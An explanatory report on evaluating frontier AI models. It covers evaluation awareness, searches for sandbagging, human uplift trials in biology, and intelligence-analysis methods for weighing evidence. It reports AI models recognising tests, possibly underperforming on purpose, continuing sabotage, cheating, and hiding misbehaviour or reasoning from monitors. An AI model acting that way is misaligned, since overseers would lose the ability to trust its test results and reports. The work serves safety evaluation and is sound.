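Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a result invalid only if it leads the model to behave differently than it would in real use. A model might behave well in a propensity test only because it expects someone to check, or deliberately do badly in a capability test.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported significantly more such mentions for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi observes that two measures for that model pointed in opposite directions.

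A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, includes findings from the UK's AISI. In AISI's main test of whether the model would undermine safety research, Opus 5 said it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. But when AISI gave it pairs of transcripts, each with one real transcript and one artificial copy, it correctly told them apart 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. AISI attributes the low rate of mentions mainly to its more realistic test environments. AISI couldn't be confident that the model's good behaviour in the tests would carry over to real use.

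Evaluators with access to a model's internals can check whether recognizing a test changes its behavior. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6's internal activity when a prompt said it was in a test and when a prompt said it wasn't, then partly suppressed the difference. With one version of this method, the model mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with misuse. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the change probably wasn't just a side effect of interfering with the model.

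In a test involving blackmail, the method almost eliminated the model's mentions of being tested. A separate tool that interprets internal activity still found signs of test awareness fairly often. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that mentions tests less often has become less aware of them.

Anthropic used the same approach to look for hidden ability on two sets of practical biology questions. Suppressing the patterns linked to tests and refusals didn't significantly change the model's accuracy. This is evidence against sandbagging on those questions, but the questions weren't the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires.

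### Searching for sandbagging

For those tests, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from several versions of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read those with suspicious grades. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

The rule for repeated failures also applies to this search. If the grader detects every case of sandbagging and finds none in n transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the sandbagging rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 transcripts. If it detects only a fraction s of cases, the bound is about 3/(n × s), which for 1,000 transcripts is 0.6% if the grader detects half of cases and 30% if it detects 1%. Anthropic doesn't know s for sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. It accepts that a search like this could easily miss subtle cases, but thinks current models would be unlikely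 to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about it.

A similar search for Opus 5 covered 850 transcripts. The grader gave 18 of them a score above the minimum for possible sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get more points from the task's grader but decided not to use it, mostly because it considered this cheating. That decision made the model's score lower but more valid. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected its results.

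In another part of the same assessment, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and counted one receipt twice. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned a grader. Such translations can be wrong, but if this one was right, someone who read only the visible reasoning would have missed part of the explanation for the double counting. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model Astra had become harder to monitor, so a search through Astra's transcripts would probably have a smaller s than the same search on an older model.

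thezvi suggests a check that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, which is to compare its scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on related harmless ones. Suppose earlier models always scored within five points of each other on restricted virology questions and ordinary microbiology questions. If a new model gets 85% on the ordinary questions and 50% on the restricted ones, evaluators should find out why. Sandbagging is only one possible reason, and a model that did badly on both sets would pass this check.

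### A checklist for deception

Intelligence analysts have a standard set of questions for judging whether an adversary is deceiving them.

1. *Motive, opportunity and means.* What would the adversary gain, does it have a way to feed us false information, and is it capable of doing so convincingly?
2. *Past practice.* Has it deceived people before, and does the present case fit the pattern?
3. *Control over sources.* Could it have influenced the people or instruments that supply our evidence?
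4. *Quality of evidence.* Do independent sources agree, and is anything missing that we would expect to see?

The answer to the third question can change how analysts interpret everything else. In 1944 Germany received many reports from its agents in Britain about where the Allies would invade France. British intelligence controlled those agents, so the agreement between their reports was very weak evidence.

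Evaluators can ask the same questions about a model, but the answers about its motive and past practice are less informative. A state that hides missiles has an obvious reason to do so. Anthropic describes a possible reason for a model to underperform, since a low score would spare it extra scrutiny and safeguards, but nobody has established that current models consistently have this motive. The lack of a known motive isn't very reassuring, because researchers can't yet reliably determine a model's goals.

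A model's opportunity to sandbag is easier to establish. A model that can tell 95% of real transcripts from artificial ones may well know when a low score would be useful. Evidence about whether models have the means to sandbag is more mixed. In one Anthropic test, Opus 5 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning, and it succeeded only about 4–5% of the time. But doing a task badly probably takes less skill than secretly doing a second one, so this result doesn't show that the model can't sandbag.

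The behaviour of earlier models is a weak guide to how a new one will behave. In one of AISI's tests, the model took over a research task after the earlier steps had already undermined the research. Claude Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 13.6% of runs, compared with 1.7% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 0.1% for Opus 5, which came out the month after Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 nevertheless has to rely partly on experience with earlier models. It also considers the incentives in training and whether the model can undermine its own assessment, which closely resemble the analysts' questions about motive and means. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major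 incident, which is evidence that evaluators don't have when they decide on a first release.

A test record with little misbehaviour can be ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. If tests of a later model found much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

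AI evaluators usually give too little attention to who controls their sources of evidence. The model being tested writes the transcripts that evaluators read, and a closely related model often grades them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to this kind of grading in Anthropic's alignment assessment because models from one family may share blind spots. When Anthropic was short of time, Opus 4.6 also helped debug the software used to test it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic for acknowledging, then largely setting aside, the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own test. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping the model away from its test software and having people or an unrelated model grade a sample of the transcripts.

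AI evaluators' greatest advantage over intelligence analysts is the quality of the evidence they can collect. They can rerun a test many times, changing only one detail that might reveal it is a test, and see whether the score changes. With the developer's cooperation, they can also compare snapshots of the model, examine its internals, or train it further on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears. A German analyst in 1944 couldn't have the same agent write the same report a hundred times, or compare copies of him from before and after the British recruited him.

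These checks take time and access that outside evaluators often lack. According to thezvi, AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6.

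## Comparing people with and without the model

In most threat models for biology and chemistry, a person does the work and the model advises, so even a valid score for the model alone doesn't show how much the person gains. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. Biology novices who could use models scored 28%. The novices may have had older models, which would explain part of the gap, but they probably also asked worse questions or failed to recognise a good answer.

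The model's score also doesn't measure what people can do without it. Uplift, like marginal risk, is the difference between the success rates with and without the model, so evaluators have to measure both. In a controlled trial, they recruit similar people, randomly assign each to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same task. If people chose their own group, the most motivated or skilled might all choose the model, and evaluators couldn't separate its effect from the effect of motivation or skill. With random assignment, the groups differ in these traits only by chance, and evaluators can use statistics to estimate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

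The two kinds of measurement can give different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run mainly by Amazon researchers, of an unreleased model. The 527 participants, all non-experts, planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack from the point of view of a fictional attacker. Experts judged that 19–69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the field, reflected expert-level instruction, which exceeded the 10% threshold in every field. But by the trial's main criterion, the model materially improved only the radiological plans. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

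### Choices that shape the result

The participants should resemble the actor in the threat model. For the biological plans, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a biology degree. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices could therefore find little uplift from a model that helps biology graduates a great deal. Experts are harder to recruit, and a model can't raise their success rate much on tasks they already do well. Experts may also gain less in laboratory work than in desk work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers used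 AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory.

Evaluators must also decide what the comparison group may use. If its members can search the internet but search engines return AI-written answers, both groups have a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which some novices used an early version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The trial could show what releasing Beam would add to what people can already download, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

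The time limit matters because a model saves people hours of searching. Someone without a model may not find the right papers in five hours, the limit in the Beam trial, but may catch up in eight weeks. A short trial is realistic for an impatient attacker and probably overstates the uplift for a patient one.

Evaluators also have to choose an endpoint, the result they will count. Final success is closest to the feared harm, but if hardly anyone succeeds, the trial produces little data. Counting completed steps produces more data, but about a less important result. As with a pass mark, evaluators should fix the endpoint before they see the results.

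Graders shouldn't know which group they are grading, because a grader who expects AI to help may mark its users generously. Gupta and colleagues withheld this information from their experts. Hiding it is harder with written plans than with laboratory samples, since a grader may recognise a model's writing style.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models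 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could make anything dangerous. It gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

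Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the comparison group. Four of the 76 people in it still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the laboratory staff measured them blind. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had found the original unrealistic with the small amounts of DNA they had supplied. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't tell which group the change would favour.

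The main endpoint was completing a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed the sequence, compared with five without.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
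| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The strongest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is weak evidence.

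People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets past the first step in a task is more likely to be counted at every later one. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was 81–96%, depending on the task.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate is also for a single task, and small gains can multiply over a project. If each of three consecutive tasks became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely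 (1.4³). The main endpoint shows no sign of such an increase, but nine successes are too few to rule it out.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the success rate is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. To have 80% power with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

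people. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the part in square brackets is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so n is about 350.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 12% | 27% | 105 |
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 8.4% | 1,800 |

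Hong and colleagues expected the rates in the top row, based on their pilot work. The experts and professional-level forecasters they surveyed predicted the rates in the row below. But about 6% of participants finished, so groups of 77 were far too small to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which reduces the 350 to about 280. They calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take about 3,600 people in total, each spending up to eight weeks in a laboratory.

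The null result is still good evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. This excludes the rise of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for, but allows for a rise from 6.6% to about 13%. Evaluators can therefore conclude that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but not that the models provided no uplift.

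It would also be a mistake to apply the result to people with more training or to an attacker who builds better software around the model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. But they gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find one and obtain the materials.

A larger effect would probably change how dangerous people think AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift.

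### Trials of written plans

Evaluators have more often asked people to write a plan, which is faster, cheaper and safer. An early red-team study, published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had 15 teams plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The experts who judged the plans found no significant difference in viability (p = 0.64). With seven or eight teams in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about one and a half standard deviations.

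In 2025, AISI reported that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It validated the scale by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory, so the scores don't depend only on how convincing the text looks.

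The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the chance of success by less than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% did with a model, which is 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, it would mean about 82% with a model, which is 1.6 times the internet group's rate.

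In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with and without Claude planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. According to Gupta and colleagues, the uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios compare scores, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high may still lack an essential step. The figures of 4.7, 2.53 and 1.4 can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a ​standard for reporting such tests proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), says that a trial like this can be very informative, but that its value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinise the method.

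Amazon's trial found the least uplift in biology, despite having far more participants than RAND's. However, Gupta and colleagues set a demanding rule for counting an improvement as uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant on at least one measure after correction for multiple tests, and it had to be at least a tenth of that measure's scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan. With roughly 45 people in each group, this rule could easily miss a moderate effect. The revision test, on the other hand, could overstate the effect, because everyone who revised a plan had the model and some of their improvement may have come from having a second day to think. A group that revised without the model would have shown how much.

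### Why plans and laboratory work can disagree

CSIS compares AISI's result with the laboratory trial and notes that AISI showed an effect on writing protocols, not on producing a virus. Both results could be right, even for the same people and the same model. Suppose a model raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 10% to 34%, but only one in ten of those people can carry it out. The share who succeed then rises from 1% to 3.4%. A trial of written protocols would detect the improvement quite easily, while a laboratory trial would need almost 600 people in each group.

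A model can also write most of a plan itself, but in the laboratory the person still has to notice when the cells look unhealthy. Laboratory work provides feedback that a writing task doesn't. Someone without a model can see a wrong method fail and try another, so the model's advantage may shrink over eight weeks.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Hindustan Times argues that a textbook alone can't teach someone why a delicate virology experiment failed and how to fix it. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

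Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND. They reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong method for joining them. Even a novice with perfect lab technique would have failed by following this advice. The analysis reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

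The trial's results fit this explanation fairly well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on manual technique and visual judgment, yet more than half of the people without a model managed it. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, where they had to work out which fragments and chemicals to use, details the models often got wrong. This suggests that wrong information was a serious barrier, although assembling DNA takes manual skill too.

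The disagreement affects what evaluators should expect from newer models. If the main barrier in 2025 was bad advice, better models will lower it, and the null result will soon be out of date. If it was a lack of tacit knowledge, the result may last longer, at least until people can get live help from a model that watches them work. Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence makes it hard to rely on tacit knowledge as a lasting safeguard, but it doesn't show how many novices would succeed with correct advice. Measuring that would take another trial.

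### Models change before the results appear

Hong and colleagues' trial ended on August 22, 2025, and they published the results on February 18, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants did most of their work with older models. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) draws the lesson that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles, even though policymakers need more of them. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on automated safety tests, concludes that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model itself.

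There are still few human trials of 2026 models, and apparently no public laboratory trial yet. The Beam trial asked two groups of ten novices, each using a different model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The median score was zero in both groups. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges the small sample but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because nobody worked without a model. The groups were also very small, and even ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Anthropic's 2026 planning exercise on crop disease also lacked a group without the model.

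Evaluators can shorten the delay by giving each new model the questions that novices asked in 2025 and having experts check the answers. This takes days instead of months and shows whether the advice has improved, but not whether novices would ask the same questions or follow the answers correctly.

Medical researchers sometimes test new drugs in platform trials, which keep the same procedures and add treatments as they become available. A laboratory could test new models this way, while continuing to recruit a comparison group without model access, because what people can find on the internet also changes.

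A follow-up trial could also repeat only DNA assembly, the task where bad advice seems to have hurt people's results most. About 18% of people without a model succeeded at it. If a new model raised that to 40%, a trial with about 65 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

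## Weighing conflicting evidence with methods from intelligence analysis

A developer judging a new model usually has conflicting evidence. For example, the model may have failed most of its automated cyber tests but done surprisingly well when a human expert steered it. Intelligence analysts often face the same problem. After US analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002, the government gave them stricter rules for wording judgments and comparing rival explanations. AI evaluators can use these rules, along with some arithmetic that the rules don't include.

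### Separate scales for probability and confidence

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed on the wording.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets fixed meanings for phrases that express probability. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sorts these phrases into seven probability bands.

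| Probability | Wording | Alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

On this scale, a developer that says its model is "unlikely" to be able to help a novice make a weapon is estimating a 20–45% chance that it could. Many readers would assume a much lower chance.

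The bands are also too coarse for rare disasters. Chances of 1% and 5% are both "remote", although the second implies five times as many expected deaths, and the scale has no term for a chance below 1%. Evaluators of severe harms should therefore give a number or a range as well as a phrase. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) examined nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them to bands like these made them less accurate. This finding weighs against an experienced analyst's objection in The Cipher Brief that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The analyst also reports that very few of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the official scale.

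Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgment is. According to ODNI, it can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Suppose two evaluators both think there is a 10% chance that a model can take over a company network. One has run hundreds of tests on thirty simulated networks, and the other has only a set of exam questions. Another week of testing might easily move the second evaluator to 2% or 40%, while the first would probably need a very surprising result to change their estimate that much.

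An ODNI directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The confusion has continued anyway. An internal paper written around 2019 and released by ODNI (2024) criticizes the directive for never defining the confidence levels, and reports that agencies used different criteria and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The paper also notes that the two scales aren't fully independent. It would be nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment, since near-certainty requires good evidence.

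Developers can make the same mistake by stating that a model almost certainly lacks a capability and adding that their tests were limited. Limited tests should make the probability itself less extreme. A better report might read: "It is very unlikely (about 10%) that this model can take over a defended company network. We have low confidence in this judgment because one team ran every test with the same software." ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, what would change their minds. Here, that might be a success by an outside team with a larger budget.

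### Competing hypotheses, step by step

People tend to pick a plausible explanation early and then collect evidence that fits it. To counter this habit, Heuer (1999) proposed an eight-step procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The procedure appears in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book of articles he first wrote for CIA analysts.

1. List every plausible explanation, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
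2. List the evidence and arguments that bear on any of them, including evidence that you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Compare the hypotheses by looking for evidence against each. Provisionally prefer the one with the least against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
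6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or if an adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones you think are wrong.
8. List future observations that would suggest a different conclusion.

The third step is the least natural because analysts usually start from a favourite hypothesis and check each piece of evidence against it, so they don't notice when it fits a rival hypothesis just as well. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under some hypotheses than under others.

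### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes were dual-use, and Iraq might have wanted them either as rotors for uranium-enrichment centrifuges or as bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. In October 2002, most of the agencies judged the attempt to be "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes and found no evidence that Iraq had meant them for centrifuges.

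The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry that reported in 2005, explains how the agencies went wrong. They all agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA emphasised this consensus to policymakers. But tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets would have been just as usable in a centrifuge, so Heuer's fourth step would have removed this evidence from the matrix.

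The tubes' dimensions were much more diagnostic. They exactly matched, including in wall thickness, those of the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 and had made from the same alloy. Such a match would be expected if the tubes were for rockets, but would take a remarkable coincidence or an elaborate disguise if they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, also thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges. A centrifuge built from them would have had only a quarter to a fifth of the capacity of a prototype that Iraq had built before 1991.

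Some of the other evidence seemed diagnostic until someone checked it. The agencies took the price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes highly unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The two main rocket analysts in that group later said they hadn't known the dimensions of Iraq's rockets.

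When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It had contractors spin the tubes at high speed, a test that would give strong evidence against centrifuges if the tubes broke but would only confirm what every agency already accepted if they survived. In January 2003, the first results of a new round of tests suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the contractors' method, and the contractors issued a correction that supported the agency's view. The CIA might have been right about the method, but it had shown far less interest in finding faults in evidence that it liked.

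Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because its supporters counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour. Iraq's statement should have counted for very little either way, since Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

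The case also shows a weakness in Heuer's fifth step. Shortly before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the better ones, which doesn't fit the rocket explanation very well. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Correct explanations often have some evidence against them, so analysts shouldn't reject a hypothesis because one piece of evidence fits it poorly.

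### A matrix for a low test score

Suppose a model scores very low on a test of breaking into computer networks, and evaluators have already checked that the test works. The model may be unable to do the tasks, the evaluators may have elicited its ability poorly, or it may be sandbagging. The matrix lists some results the evaluators might get and how well each would fit these explanations.

| Evidence | Unable | Poorly elicited | Sandbagging |
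|---|---|---|---|
| The first score is low | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The model's written reasoning doesn't mention holding back | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| The score is just as low on harmless tasks that need the same skill | Expected | Possible | Surprising |
| The score rises sharply with better tools and prompts | Surprising | Expected | Possible |
| The score rises sharply after training on one or two worked examples | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
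| The score rises when the prompt says that nothing depends on the result | Surprising | Surprising | Expected |

Evaluators can't use the low score that prompted the investigation to determine its cause. A sharp rise with better tools or a little training would be strong evidence that the model has the ability, but wouldn't explain why it failed before. The reason may not matter for a decision about misuse, because an attacker could draw out the ability whether the model failed deliberately or because of a bad prompt. It matters more for interpreting other test results, because a model that deliberately fails one test may be doing so on others, whereas a bad prompt affects only one.

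In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can tell these explanations apart. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything. An improvement after training is therefore good evidence that a model has the ability, but weak evidence that it was sandbagging.

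Sandbagging is also the hypothesis most likely to become impossible to disprove, as the centrifuge theory did. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can explain away a clean transcript by claiming the model hides its reasoning, and a low score on harmless tasks by claiming it hides its skills everywhere. Each explanation could be true, but the hypothesis should become less probable every time it needs another. Evaluators can guard against this problem by writing down, before an experiment, which result would count against sandbagging.

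### Updating on a negative result

If evaluators can put rough numbers on the words in a matrix, such as "expected" and "surprising", they can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change their minds, which the words alone don't show.

Suppose that before running a test, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. This probability is their prior. The test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 5% of the time when it is absent. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 60 of them. Of the 800 without it, 760 would test negative. So 60 of the 820 models that tested negative, or about 7%, would have the capability.

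If the test detects the capability only 30% of the time, it misses 140 of the 200 models that have it. Of the 900 models that now test negative, about 16% have the capability. The evaluators started with an estimate of 20%, so they learn very little from a negative result.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. To update, evaluators multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

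odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A negative result on the better test has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying the two gives new odds of about 0.08, which is a probability of 7%.

| Detection probability | Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Negative | 0.32 | 7% |
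| 30% | Negative | 0.74 | 16% |
| 70% | Positive | 14 | 78% |
| 30% | Positive | 6 | 60% |

A weak test can still be useful when it comes back positive, but its negative results warrant distrust. On ODNI's scale, 7% and 16% are both "very unlikely", so readers of a report that used only that phrase couldn't tell a fairly informative test from a nearly useless one.

Evaluators rarely know the detection probability. They can estimate it by running the test on models known to have the capability, including models trained to hide it. Suppose the test finds the capability in seven of ten such models. An exact 95% interval for the detection probability runs from about 35% to 93%, so after a negative result, the chance that a new model has the capability could be from about 2% to 15%. The evaluators could then report 7% as their best estimate and give this range as a reason for their low confidence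 in that estimate.

The same method works with more than two hypotheses. Suppose the evaluators with the low score give a 60% chance to inability, 30% to poor elicitation and 10% to sandbagging. They rerun the test with much better tools and prompts, and the score stays low. They estimate that this result had a 95% chance if the model is unable, 30% if the first elicitation was poor, and 90% if the model is sandbagging. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of the result under that hypothesis gives 0.57, 0.09 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives new probabilities of 76%, 12% and 12%. The chance that the model has the ability has fallen from 40% to 24%. Sandbagging has become slightly more probable, because better tools do little to expose a model that is failing on purpose.

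### Tests that fail together

If evaluators ran a second, independent test with the same 70% detection probability, a negative result would reduce the chance that the model has the capability from 7% to about 2%. After five such negative results, the chance would be below 0.1%.

But if the first test missed the capability because of a badly designed tool, and all five tests use that tool, the other four would miss it too, so the chance should stay at about 7%. Most real cases lie between these extremes. For the second test, evaluators need to estimate how likely another negative is if the model has the capability and the first test has already missed it. If that probability is 80% instead of 30%, the second negative reduces the chance only from about 7% to 6%.

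The agencies that misjudged Iraq made this mistake with their evidence on biological weapons. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball invented a story that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him in less than two years, and in October 2002 the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission noted that frequent reports on a topic seem to confirm one another even when they all come from one source.

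A developer's test results can depend on one another in the same way. Ten benchmarks are close to a single source if the same team ran them with the same scaffold and used the same model to grade them. Evaluators can account for this by merging matrix rows that could be wrong for the same reason. If they can run one more test, they will usually learn more by changing something the earlier tests had in common, for example by giving the model to a different team with its own tools.

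### Evidence on whether the techniques work

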